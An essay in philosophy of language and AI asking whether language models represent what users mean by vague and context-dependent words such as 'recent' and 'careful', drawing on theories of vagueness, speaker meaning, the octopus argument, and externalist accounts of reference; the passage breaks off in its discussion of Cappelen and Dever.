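# Whether language models represent what users mean by vague and context-dependent words

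## What vague and context-dependent words leave open

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People give them requests in ordinary language, and some models, called agents, can now carry out those requests using tools such as a file system or a web browser. Requests in ordinary language leave a good deal unsaid. A human assistant fills the gaps using knowledge of the person and the job. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model does anything comparable or only produces text that fits the words of the request.

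Suppose a user types "summarise the recent papers on this drug". A person or model answering this has to decide how old a paper can be and still count as recent. A two-year limit might suit a drug that doctors have prescribed for decades. But if the drug reached the market last spring, nearly every paper on it is recent, so "recent" hardly narrows the search. The user also hasn't said whether to include preprints or studies in mice, or how long the summary should be.

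Another user gives an agent a task and adds "be careful with the database". The phrase leaves open what the danger is, which might be losing records, leaking private ones, or stalling a live service while customers are using it. It also leaves open how much care to take. The agent could make a backup and proceed, work only on a copy, or stop for permission before each change, but a user who only wanted a backup would find the constant questions frustrating.

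### Vagueness, ambiguity, context dependence, underspecification

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary and has borderline cases, which competent speakers can neither clearly apply the word to nor clearly refuse it to, even when they know all the facts. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Picasso is clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly is not, but there are borderline cases in between because the way we use the word doesn't specify an exact number of hairs.

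The condition about knowing all the facts rules out doubts that further inquiry could settle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and consult a weight-for-height chart. If some such method settles the question, her doubt concerned only her means of finding out. A vague word also has cases that no method can settle. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in a dictionary entry of 1902, attributed these cases to the speaker rather than to the hearer's ignorance. Nobody can say whether the speaker would have included or excluded them, "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". On Peirce's definition, a hearer could know everything about the user who wants recent papers and still find no answer to whether a twenty-month-old paper counts.

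An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Some theorists treat vagueness as a kind of ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does too, but adds that the readings of a vague word like "tall" are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Speakers can resolve ambiguity in a way they can't resolve vagueness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone who says "child" can declare that she meant a young person and not merely somebody's offspring, and stay within the word's literal meanings. If she declares that she meant "person under eighteen", she is drawing a new line for a purpose, and her intention alone can't make that the literal meaning of "child".

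A context-dependent word contributes different things to what people say on different occasions. "Tomorrow" refers to a new day every day, yet it is hardly vague, because the day begins and ends at midnight. The phrase "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" depends little on context, because it names the comparison group, but it is still vague, because there are eighteenth-century Frenchmen for whom one could not say whether it is true.

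Underspecification is a property of requests more than of words. A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the hearer must settle to carry it out. "Save this chart as an image" doesn't specify a file format, though none of its words has troublesome borderline cases. The omission can be deliberate. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a girl says only that she wants a toy rather than clothes, partly because she would like a surprise. An uncle who tried to work out which toy she had in mind would have misunderstood her.

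"Recent" is both vague and context-dependent. Fixing the subject, date and purpose of a search greatly narrows the range of sensible cut-offs, but not to a single day.

### Thresholds and comparison classes

Linguists have an account of gradable words, words that allow of more and less, which shows where the context enters. In one tradition that Kennedy describes in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, the adjective "tall" by itself expresses a relation between a thing *x* and a degree *d* on a scale:

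tall(*x*, *d*): the height of *x* is at least as great as *d*.

Other words in the sentence can supply the degree. "Six feet tall" supplies six feet, and "taller than Lee" requires a height above Lee's. Plain "tall" supplies nothing, so the occasion has to provide a threshold, the point on the scale beyond which the word applies on that use. One can treat "recent" in the same way with the scale turned round:

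recent(*x*, *d*): the age of *x* is at most *d*.

The account explains why "taller" is precise although "tall" is vague. If Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm, "Kim is taller than Lee" is clearly true, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong.

The threshold depends partly on the comparison class, the group against which speakers judge the thing. A child of 120 cm is tall for a five-year-old but would be very short for an adult. The class alone does not settle the threshold, however. People find it hard to reject the claim that anyone just slightly shorter than a tall person is also tall. If "tall" meant "of at least average height for the class", they should find this easy, since somebody slightly shorter may fall just below the average. Kennedy proposes instead that a tall person's height must "stand out". This preserves the vagueness, because when two heights are almost equal,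 one can hardly stand out if the other does not.

Some gradable words have a natural cutoff. "Straight" can mean perfectly straight, and "bent" can mean bent at all. Kennedy calls such adjectives absolute. "Empty" is another, so an agent told to delete the empty tables in a database can look for tables with no rows. If the agent is told to delete the big tables, it has no similar test, because "big" has no natural minimum size.

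"Careful" is harder than any of these because it has no single scale. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes words such as "good" and "intelligent" as leaving open which qualities matter, how to weigh them against each other, and how much is enough. "Careful" seems to work the same way. An agent that backs everything up but prints customers' addresses in its log is careful in one respect and careless in another. Whether it is more careful than an agent with the opposite habits may have no answer until someone says which risk matters.

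How long ago "recently" can mean depends on the event. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an earlier survey by the same researchers, in which adult native speakers of English rated sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently" after learning how long ago the birthday was. The survey covered six events, from brushing one's teeth to getting married, with seven elapsed times and 100 participants for each event. The researchers then fitted a model in which each adverb has one fixed curve and each event stretches or compresses it, so the event serves as the comparison class. The stretch for a marriage was about 2,500 times that for brushing teeth. The published parameters imply that the fitted curve for "recently" falls to one half after roughly two hours for brushing teeth, a month for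 a birthday, and seven or eight months for a marriage.

So one word with one meaning can yield very different time spans, which vary systematically. The smoothness of the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted them to a hundred people's ratings at once, and a hundred people with sharp but different cut-offs would also produce a smooth curve. The Open Encyclopedia reports that who counts as "old" varies with whether a sixteen-year-old or a fifty-year-old is judging, and that a person's own height influences whom he calls tall. Because people differ in these ways, an average over speakers is a good guide to how a word is generally used but only a rough guide to what one user means by it.

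### The rule, the occasion and the speaker

In *Demonstratives*, an essay that circulated in the 1970s, the philosopher David Kaplan separated two kinds of "meaning" that people confuse. A word such as "I" has a character, the fixed rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. It also has a content on each occasion, which is the particular person speaking. Two people who say "I am tired" follow the same rule but say different things. "I", "here" and "tomorrow" are indexicals, words whose reference depends by rule on who speaks, where and when.

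"Recent" partly fits this scheme. It picks out a period that ends at the moment of speaking, so the same request for recent papers calls for different papers in 2020 and in 2026. The date of the request settles when the period ends, but nothing as public settles how far back it goes.

The hearer has to look to the speaker to settle what vague and context-dependent words leave open. Most later work on speaker meaning, which is what a speaker intends to get across by an utterance, begins from the account in Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957). On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce a response in a hearer, such as a belief or an action, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for responding. Grice wanted to exclude cases where someone merely contrives to produce a response.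 A man who leaves somebody else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to form a belief, but he does not mean anything by the handkerchief, and his plan works only if the detective fails to recognise his intention.

A user who tells an agent to "be careful with the database" may mean that it should leave the billing records alone. That meaning isn't in any dictionary definition of "careful". If the agent infers it, it does so from the fact that the user bothered to give the warning and from their common ground, which is what both take for granted and assume the other takes for granted too.

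Grice's account also implies that a speaker means only what she intends to convey. If a user never thought about preprints, she had no intention about them. Her request is underspecified on that point, and a hearer who claims to know what she "really meant" is inventing an answer.

### The sorites argument

The sorites paradox suggests that the user may not intend any cut-off when she says "recent". The paradox is named after the Greek *soros*, a heap, and is traditionally credited to Eubulides, who asked in the fourth century BC how many grains make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for an argument of this kind: the cases are ordered on the scale that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases differ very little, and the word is true of the first case and false of the last. The word "recent" meets all three when papers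 are ordered by their age in days.

1. A paper published today is recent.
2. For every number *n*, if a paper *n* days old is recent, so is a paper *n* + 1 days old.
3. Therefore a paper 36,500 days old is recent.

A century-old paper is not recent, so the argument must go wrong somewhere. The first premise is beyond dispute and the logic is ordinary mathematical induction, so the problem must be the second premise, that a paper recent at *n* days is still recent a day later. But in classical logic, denying that premise means accepting that for some number *n*, a paper is recent at *n* days and not recent a day later, which also seems absurd. If the second premise is true, "recent" has a property philosophers call tolerance, which means that a small enough change never affects whether the word applies.

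Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, accept the sharp boundary. They hold that there is a last day on which a paper counts as recent, but that nobody can know which day it is, because it depends on how speakers at large are disposed to use the word, in a way too complex for anyone to trace. Critics find it hard to believe that such loose habits could fix so exact a line. Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that usage allows many ways of making the word precise and selects none of them. A statement is true if it is true on all the admissible ways, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "There is a last day" is therefore true, although there is no particular day of which it is true that it is the last, and some readers find this evasive. Degree theorists give borderline statements a value between 0 (fully false) and 1 (fully true). Each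 step along the series then makes the statement slightly less true, and the small reductions add up. Critics object that the theory replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, and that on the usual rules "this paper is recent and it is not recent" can be half true when it should be plainly false.

The dispute between these theories matters less for a hearer than one might expect, because none of them gives the user a cut-off that she could report. Even the sharp boundary that epistemicists posit is a fact about the language as a whole, and she knows no better than anyone else where it lies. If she asks for "recent" papers, a hearer who takes her to mean exactly the last 730 days has therefore misunderstood her, even if two years is a sensible working choice. A faithful representation of what she meant may have to be graded, with papers from last month clearly included, papers from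 the last century clearly excluded, and papers in between counting as less recent the older they are.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates such a slope with a threshold for "tall" that varies, following a bell-shaped distribution centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man's height exceeds the threshold is then about 16 per cent at 175 cm, 50 per cent at 180 cm and 84 per cent at 185 cm. With a fixed threshold, the answer would jump from no to yes at a single height.

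But a slope can represent two different conditions. One user has a definite cutoff in mind that the hearer doesn't know. She last reviewed the literature in March of last year and wants everything that has appeared since. In her case, the slope reflects the hearer's uncertainty about the cutoff, which a question would resolve. Another user has no cutoff in mind and would have to invent one if asked. Either way, the hearer must eventually include the twenty-month-old paper or leave it out. Where to cut then depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and omitting a safety trial may well do more harm than including an unneeded old paper.

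### How a language model takes in a request

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe how developers train a language model. They start with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. They have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages from an enormous body of text, such as "mat" after "The cat is on the". After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions of steps. In a second stage, people rank alternative answers, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its scores to train the language model further. Developers can use this stage to encourage the model to ask clarifying questions when a prompt is ambiguous.

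The software splits a request into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers revise these lists in turn, and a mechanism called self-attention lets earlier tokens affect how each one is revised. "Recent" can therefore have a different internal state after a paragraph about earthquakes than after one about a drug. Later words cannot change that state, so in "the recent papers on this drug" the network can combine "recent" with "drug" only in the states of "drug" and the tokens after it. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so anything specific to what this user means by "recent" must come from the input. That includes today's date, without which the model can rely only on what its training text suggests about the present.

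### Four claims in one sentence

"The model represents what the user means" can make several claims, and people who argue about it often have different ones in view.

The claim that a language model represents what users mean by a vague word such as "recent" may mean only that the model's answers fit ordinary usage. Where most people would call a marriage recent, the model's answers match theirs, and where people hesitate, its answers are qualified or vary. Researchers can test this by putting the same questions to models and to people.

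Saying that a language model represents what users mean by a vague word may mean that its answers shift correctly with context. The way to test this is to keep the word the same and change the context, such as from brushing teeth to marriages or from toddlers to adults. A model that treats "recently" as the same length of time for every event could do well on a narrow set of questions but fail when the event changes.

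A more demanding claim is that some internal state of the model carries this user's standard, affects the output, and can be wrong. Researchers can look for the standard with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the state and see whether the answer changes accordingly. The possibility of error distinguishes a state that represents the standard from one that merely affects the answer. If the user means the eighteen months since a safety warning and the state corresponds to five years, the state misrepresents her standard.

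Another claim is that the model's words refer to the same things as the user's words. A word refers to the thing or things in the world that it stands for. Here, that would mean the drug's name in the model's summary stands for the compound the user is asking about. According to semantic externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's head, such as the word's history.

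Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for another. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to anything a judge might ask. Its answers would fit ordinary usage and any context its designers had foreseen, but it would only be looking them up. Millière and Buckner think that language models are more than Blockheads, but they treat Blockhead as the hypothesis that evidence must rule out, and they conclude that good behaviour alone cannot rule it out. They also reject the argument that a model cannot understand because it merely predicts tokens, which they compare to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings.

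A model might also depart from ordinary usage because it correctly represents what a user means. For example, if a user calls anything after 1990 "recent", a model might represent her unusual standard and act on it. If externalists are right, what a model's words refer to depends partly on things outside the model, so examining its internal states could not by itself show what they refer to.

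## The view that model output has no meaning of its own

Some linguists and philosophers hold that a language model's words refer to nothing, however fluent they are. On their view, a model that summarises "the recent papers on this drug" has made no claim about the drug or the papers, and the person reading the summary supplies its meaning. Bender and Koller (2020) gave an influential argument of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Writing about models such as BERT and GPT-2, they argued that no system trained only on text can learn what the text means.

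### Form and communicative intent

Bender and Koller call any observable piece of language a form, whether it consists of marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with a form, such as passing on a fact or getting somebody to open a window, and it concerns something outside language. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents:

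M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. Understanding an utterance means recovering *i* from *e*. A listener starts from the expression's standing meaning, which is the same in every context, and then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. A listener who knows only the standing meaning of "recent" can't work out which papers a particular user wants.

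A model is trained only on expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that it can learn neither standing meanings nor intents, because the data don't include what the expressions are connected to. They compare it to a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs. They argue that nobody would expect that model to be able to run a program, because nothing in its training showed what programs do.

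### The octopus

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

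O does well as long as A chats about her day, because such talk is mostly social and a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for, so he couldn't build the catapult even if he had the materials. But he has noticed that these words occur in the same surroundings as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" He sends the same reply, and A may well accept it. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to send, and A would discover the deception if she had time.

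The catapult episode is the most important part of the argument because O's reply satisfies A. People who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A assumes that this sender does too and interprets the message accordingly. Her satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that O understood her instructions. Similarly, a user who is pleased with a fluent summary may be supplying its meaning herself.

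The bear episode is a prediction about behaviour, and it no longer holds. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea in 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but a current chatbot would give usable advice. Bender and Koller also argued that O would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people constantly have new things to say, but a system that generalises from what it has seen doesn't need to memorise every reply.

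The argument from principle still holds despite that failure, but it covers less than people often suppose. Bender and Koller restrict it to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from sentences that people have labelled according to whether one follows from another. The argument only partly applies to chatbots, because developers also train them on people's rankings of answers. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, accordingly treats bare language models and chatbots trained on feedback separately. Rankings carry information about what people wanted from a request, but they reflect the preferences of raters in general, not those of the current user.

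Text may also contain more evidence of intent than the octopus story suggests. *Language Models as Agent Models*, a 2022 paper, points out that people write documents to achieve goals. A model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely writer, and these inferences can affect its output much as intentions affect what a person writes.

"Recent" is also easier for O to learn than "coconut". If A and B call some weddings recent and elsewhere give their dates, O can learn how long after a wedding they still call it recent, though he has never seen a wedding and won't know what one is. So the octopus example is a better argument against shared reference than against the claim that a model can learn how people use a vague word.

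### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for a more sweeping conclusion:

1. A model's output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.
3. Therefore a model's output has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim that meaning needs intentions with examples about a speaker called Sita. Suppose she says "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether the sentence is about a flying mammal or sports equipment seems to depend on what she intends. Now suppose she believes the object is the animal, but everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixes what "bat" means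 here, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example for context-dependent words is "Malik is quite tall," said by Sita about a five-year-old she babysits. Malik is 130 cm tall, and the average for boys his age is 102 to 109 cm, a figure they take from ChatGPT. Sita's remark is true if the comparison class is five-year-old boys and false if it is human beings in general. They hold that her intention determines the class. When a model outputs the same sentence without such an intention, nothing determines the class, so the sentence's content is indeterminate.

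Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to words that are neither ambiguous nor context-dependent. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and convention determines what it means in each. "Boot" is footwear in Canada but can be part of a car in Britain, so even a speaker who uses the word conventionally must be following one set of conventions rather than another. Intentions alone aren't enough, since Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to think anyone will understand her. But they argue that without any intention, nothing makes the string a word of English rather than of some other language.

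The claim that models lack the required intentions rests on how they work. A model processes only numbers that stand for tokens, which often don't match words or other meaningful units. The same kind of network could as easily process protein sequences or brain scans. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens correctly, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. Sita draws on beliefs about trains and streets when she gives directions to a university, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the model has only statistics about which tokens occur together. They also say that it picks among likely tokens partly at random, which is why it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

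### Ersatz meaning

People learn things from chatbot output, such as the average height of five-year-old boys, which is odd if the output is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning, the meaning a reader attributes to text by in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Suppose an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. Sita will read it as English even if she watched the ant make it, though if pressed she will agree that the trail itself means nothing.

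Pretending that a model's output has meaning can be useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about whether "bat" in the answer refers to the animal or to sports equipment. The user should still take it to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and is more likely to teach her something. If she took it to mean sports equipment, she would learn nothing, but on their view she wouldn't have misunderstood the answer, because it had no meaning.

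The comparison with the ant is weak in one respect. The ant's trail resembles a sentence by accident, and its next trail almost certainly won't. A chatbot's answers fit question after question because of the text it learned from. Ersatz meaning describes the reader's pretence that the answers have meaning, but that pretence can't explain why they are so regularly worth interpreting. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute the regularity to statistical properties that stand in for meaning, so the important question is whether those properties amount to a representation of meaning.

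### Whether words need an intention behind them

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the claim that meaning requires intentions, for people as well as chatbots. Suppose someone intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" instead of "cats". What she said is false, and she would lose the point in a trivia contest. The word "rats" had its ordinary meaning even though she never intended to use it. On Stone and Stojnić's account, a word has its conventional meaning once the speaker's language system has selected it, whatever the speaker had in mind.

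This account can also accommodate the example of Sita and the bat. English has two words spelled "bat", and Sita both intended and selected the one for the animal, so the example can't show whether her intention or her selection of the word fixed her meaning. Malik's case is harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain. They argue that conventions of discourse settle whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to, but it isn't obvious what convention would select five-year-old boys as the comparison class for "tall". It is more plausible that the speaker's intention selects it.

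Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject externalist accounts, on which a model's words get their reference from the community whose text it learned from. But a defence of the claim that model output has meaning, whether externalist or not, doesn't address how models interpret what users write.

### Producing words and interpreting them

The claim that meaning needs intentions applies to whoever produces the words, and a user who types a request has intentions. If she writes that Malik is quite tall and asks what size of coat to buy him, her words already have a comparison class, which the model has to recover. To do that, it needs information about her intention, but it doesn't need an intention of its own about Malik. A model could therefore interpret the user correctly even if everything it writes is meaningless.

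Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "tall" in a model's output is indeterminate "assuming that it is not piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". This could be a very large exception, because almost everything a chatbot writes follows a user's prompt. If a user asks for recent papers and the model lists "recent papers", "recent" in its answer could have the user's standard for what counts as recent.

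However, it is hard to see how Hattiangadi and Schoubye can allow this, because on their account, borrowing a word's meaning from another speaker takes an intention, conscious or not, to defer to that speaker. If models can't have such intentions, they can't borrow the user's meaning. And if borrowing doesn't require this intention after all, output can have a meaning even if the model intends nothing by it.

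The argument is also weak when applied to an agent's actions. When an agent issues a command that deletes a table, the database software determines what the command does. Bender and Koller make a related point about Java, whose programs they interpret as functions from inputs to outputs. The user can judge whether deleting the table was compatible with what she meant by "be careful" even if the agent's sentences mean nothing.

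An interpreter can understand a speaker's words and still miss what the speaker meant. In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six. It is five o'clock, but his watch stopped at four. He looks at it, points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. An agent that took a user's warning at face value could make the same claim, but it would still have failed to do what she meant.

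Only the part of the sceptical case about what models can represent also applies to interpretation. Bender and Koller's argument applies directly, because they define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that models can't interpret other people's communicative intentions, for the same reasons they give for denying that models have intentions themselves. If a model's internal states cannot distinguish the two meanings of "bat", it can neither intend one of them nor recognise which one a user intended.

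### Whether models have implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which guide behaviour without a conscious plan and without the speaker having to put them into words. Their reason is that a child can speak meaningfully without having the concept of a convention. They define implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. For example, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

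This means that experiments could refute their claim about models. A model would meet much of the definition if it had an internal state that distinguished one meaning from the other and controlled what it wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the initial vector, but the network's layers then revise it using earlier words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training would separate the two meanings of "racket". Some occurrences help to predict words such as "serve" and others help to predict words such as "din", so their vectors move apart. They cite experiments in which language models distinguished fine-grained word senses.

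There is also evidence that internal states control output several words ahead. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that Anthropic researchers had observed the company's model Claude planning to use "rabbit" before it began a line to rhyme with "grab it". *What's the plan?*, a 2026 paper, found similar planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. When a model was going to answer a question with "elephant", it represented that answer by the end of the question, and the representation led it to write "an" first. The researchers could change such plans by altering the model's internal states. However, these are plans to use particular words, and a plan to write "bat" leaves open whether the word means the animal or the piece of sports equipment.

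An experiment in *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) comes closer to interpretation. Each message ended with a person sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse, in exactly the same words. The preceding sentence indicated whether they wanted recognition or criticism. In all six models tested, a probe identified which the sender wanted, even when the wording was new to it, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. In another version, the context only implied the sender's preference (a birthday present for a parent, or a piece for a portfolio). The probe was still right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the word-counting classifier.

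The information didn't always affect the reply. One small model withheld unwanted feedback only 65 per cent of the time when the sender wanted recognition. Kwon then steered the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state as it wrote, and the figure rose to 98 per cent. The effect persisted when the model chose its words partly at random, at a setting close to the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe as typical. An internal state can therefore reliably control what kind of reply a model gives even when the model chooses its words partly at random.

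This is good evidence that a model can register what a sender wants, but weaker evidence that it has implicit intentions. Kwon is an independent researcher who tested fairly small models. The probe also distinguished senders who wanted support from senders who wanted help, but the steering tests covered only recognition and criticism. The direction that worked came from a search across the model's layers, and at the strength needed, steering could override an explicit request for criticism. So the experiment shows that researchers can use a state of this kind to control replies, but not that the model normally uses it to shape its replies.

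Even after a clear success, a model would still lack the intentions in Grice's account, in which a speaker intends to change a hearer's mind partly by getting the hearer to recognize that very intention. Stone and Stojnić, who defend the meaningfulness of chatbot output, doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce text that scores well with a model of raters' preferences, and text can score well without conveying any particular claim. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, listed on PhilPeople, Iwan Williams compares two kinds of internal representation with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, with mixed results. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could exclude models by setting stricter requirements for implicit intentions, but children would still have to meet them.

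They also have an argument about what the internal states represent. If a community spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and its texts were statistically identical to ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on our texts. Nothing inside the model would then depend on what the words mean.

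This is a serious problem for the claim that a model's internal states alone fix what its words refer to, but less of a problem for "recent". If "recently" meant "long ago" in English*, people would write it next to different dates, and the texts would no longer match ours. The texts would stay identical only if the meanings of "month", "year" and many other words also changed to compensate. The relations between "recently" and the other time words would then stay the same, and a model could use them to work out which papers a user wants.

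In a more direct test, researchers could give a model the sentence "Malik is quite tall" after a passage that makes him either a five-year-old or a professional basketball player, and look for an internal state that differs between the two cases. They would then transfer that state from one case to the other and ask about other things, such as his coat size and whether he can reach a high shelf. If all the answers changed together, the state would be acting as the comparison class, and it would be hard to deny that the model had represented what "tall" meant in that passage. If only the wording of its replies changed, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's scepticism would be much better supported. The range of questions matters because Friedman and Duede (2026) warn in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match internal states to beliefs or intentions are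 too fragile without a grounding in behaviour.

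## The view that model words refer through the language community

Many people who never met Napoleon, and know little about him except that he was a French emperor, can still use his name to refer to him and nobody else. Externalists explain this by the history of the name, which goes back through generations of speakers to Napoleon. Some externalists think the same kind of history links the words in a language model's output to things in the world. If they are right, a model's summary of papers on a drug can refer to that drug, even though the model has only processed text.

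### Reference without knowledge

Philosophers long thought that a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker believes. Saul Kripke attacked this view in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) quotes his example of a man who has heard of Richard Feynman but knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. That description fits many people, so it can't be what makes the name refer to Feynman when the man uses it. Kripke proposed that a chain of speakers does this instead. Somebody names a baby (Kripke calls this a baptism), other people learn the name from those who were there, and they pass it on. The man refers to Feynman because he learned the name through this chain.

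Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water" in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have shared all their beliefs about what they called "water". Yet her word referred to H₂O and her counterpart's to XYZ, because those were the liquids their communities had been talking about.

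### Peano, Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these arguments to language models. They too use the example of ants whose tracks look like a sentence, in this case "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words to a friend. He has just read the claim in a one-sentence article, and he has never heard anything else about Peano. Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of someone else. But his message is still about Peano, which is why it is false.

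Mandelkern and Linzen explain this difference by the fact that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain it, since he knows next to nothing about Peano. Now suppose that a model trains on the same article and outputs the same sentence. The model has no experience with Peano, but neither does Luke, so this lack doesn't rule out reference. People wrote the strings in the model's training data in the course of referring to things. Mandelkern and Linzen think that this "natural history" may give the model's words a reference, even if the model has no access to it.

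Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that their argument doesn't quite answer Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system can learn from text what words stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen ask instead whether the system's words stand for anything. On their view, when the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment uses the word "coconut", it could refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't recognise one.

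The question then is whether a model belongs to a language community, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle. They point out that chatbots converse in ordinary ways, and they describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies, which he gradually learns to use well. Most people would presumably accept that he has joined the community and can refer to Peano, so it is hard to argue that isolation alone prevents reference. But Izzy is a human being who sends messages such as "Get me out of here!", and readers may accept him as a speaker because they assume that he has a mind and wants to get out. Whether a model has a mind or wants anything is part of the dispute.

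### The intention to defer

Kripke himself thought that a speaker inherits a name's reference only if he intends to use the name with the same reference as the person he learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor when he calls the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist account of Peano but say that the account requires this deferential intention, which they think models can't have.

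Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be minimal, because children use names successfully without ever thinking about speech communities, and it would be unfair to ask more of a model than of a child. They leave open whether models meet even this standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak as the community does is not enough. The community uses "bat" for two kinds of thing, so something more specific has to determine which kind the word refers to on a given occasion.

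Kripke's aardvark example suggests a way to test part of this. A user can tell a chatbot that she has named her aardvark Napoleon, then ask what Napoleon eats and what Napoleon did at Austerlitz. If the chatbot reliably keeps the animal and the emperor apart, something in the model must separate the two uses of the name and affect what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a similar account of the human case, in which a speaker who gives an old name to her aardvark acquires a second concept, and that concept explains her new uses of the name. A model that passed the test might still lack an intention to defer, but it would be hard to find a very different way to show that a young child has one.

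### The source of the information

Cappelen and Dever don't require the intention at all. They find "crippling anthropocentric biases" in standard externalist theories, which philosophers designed with human speakers in mind, according to Mandelkern and Linzen. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. They picture the information as a file with a name on it. The name refers to whatever the information mostly came from, even if the information is false.

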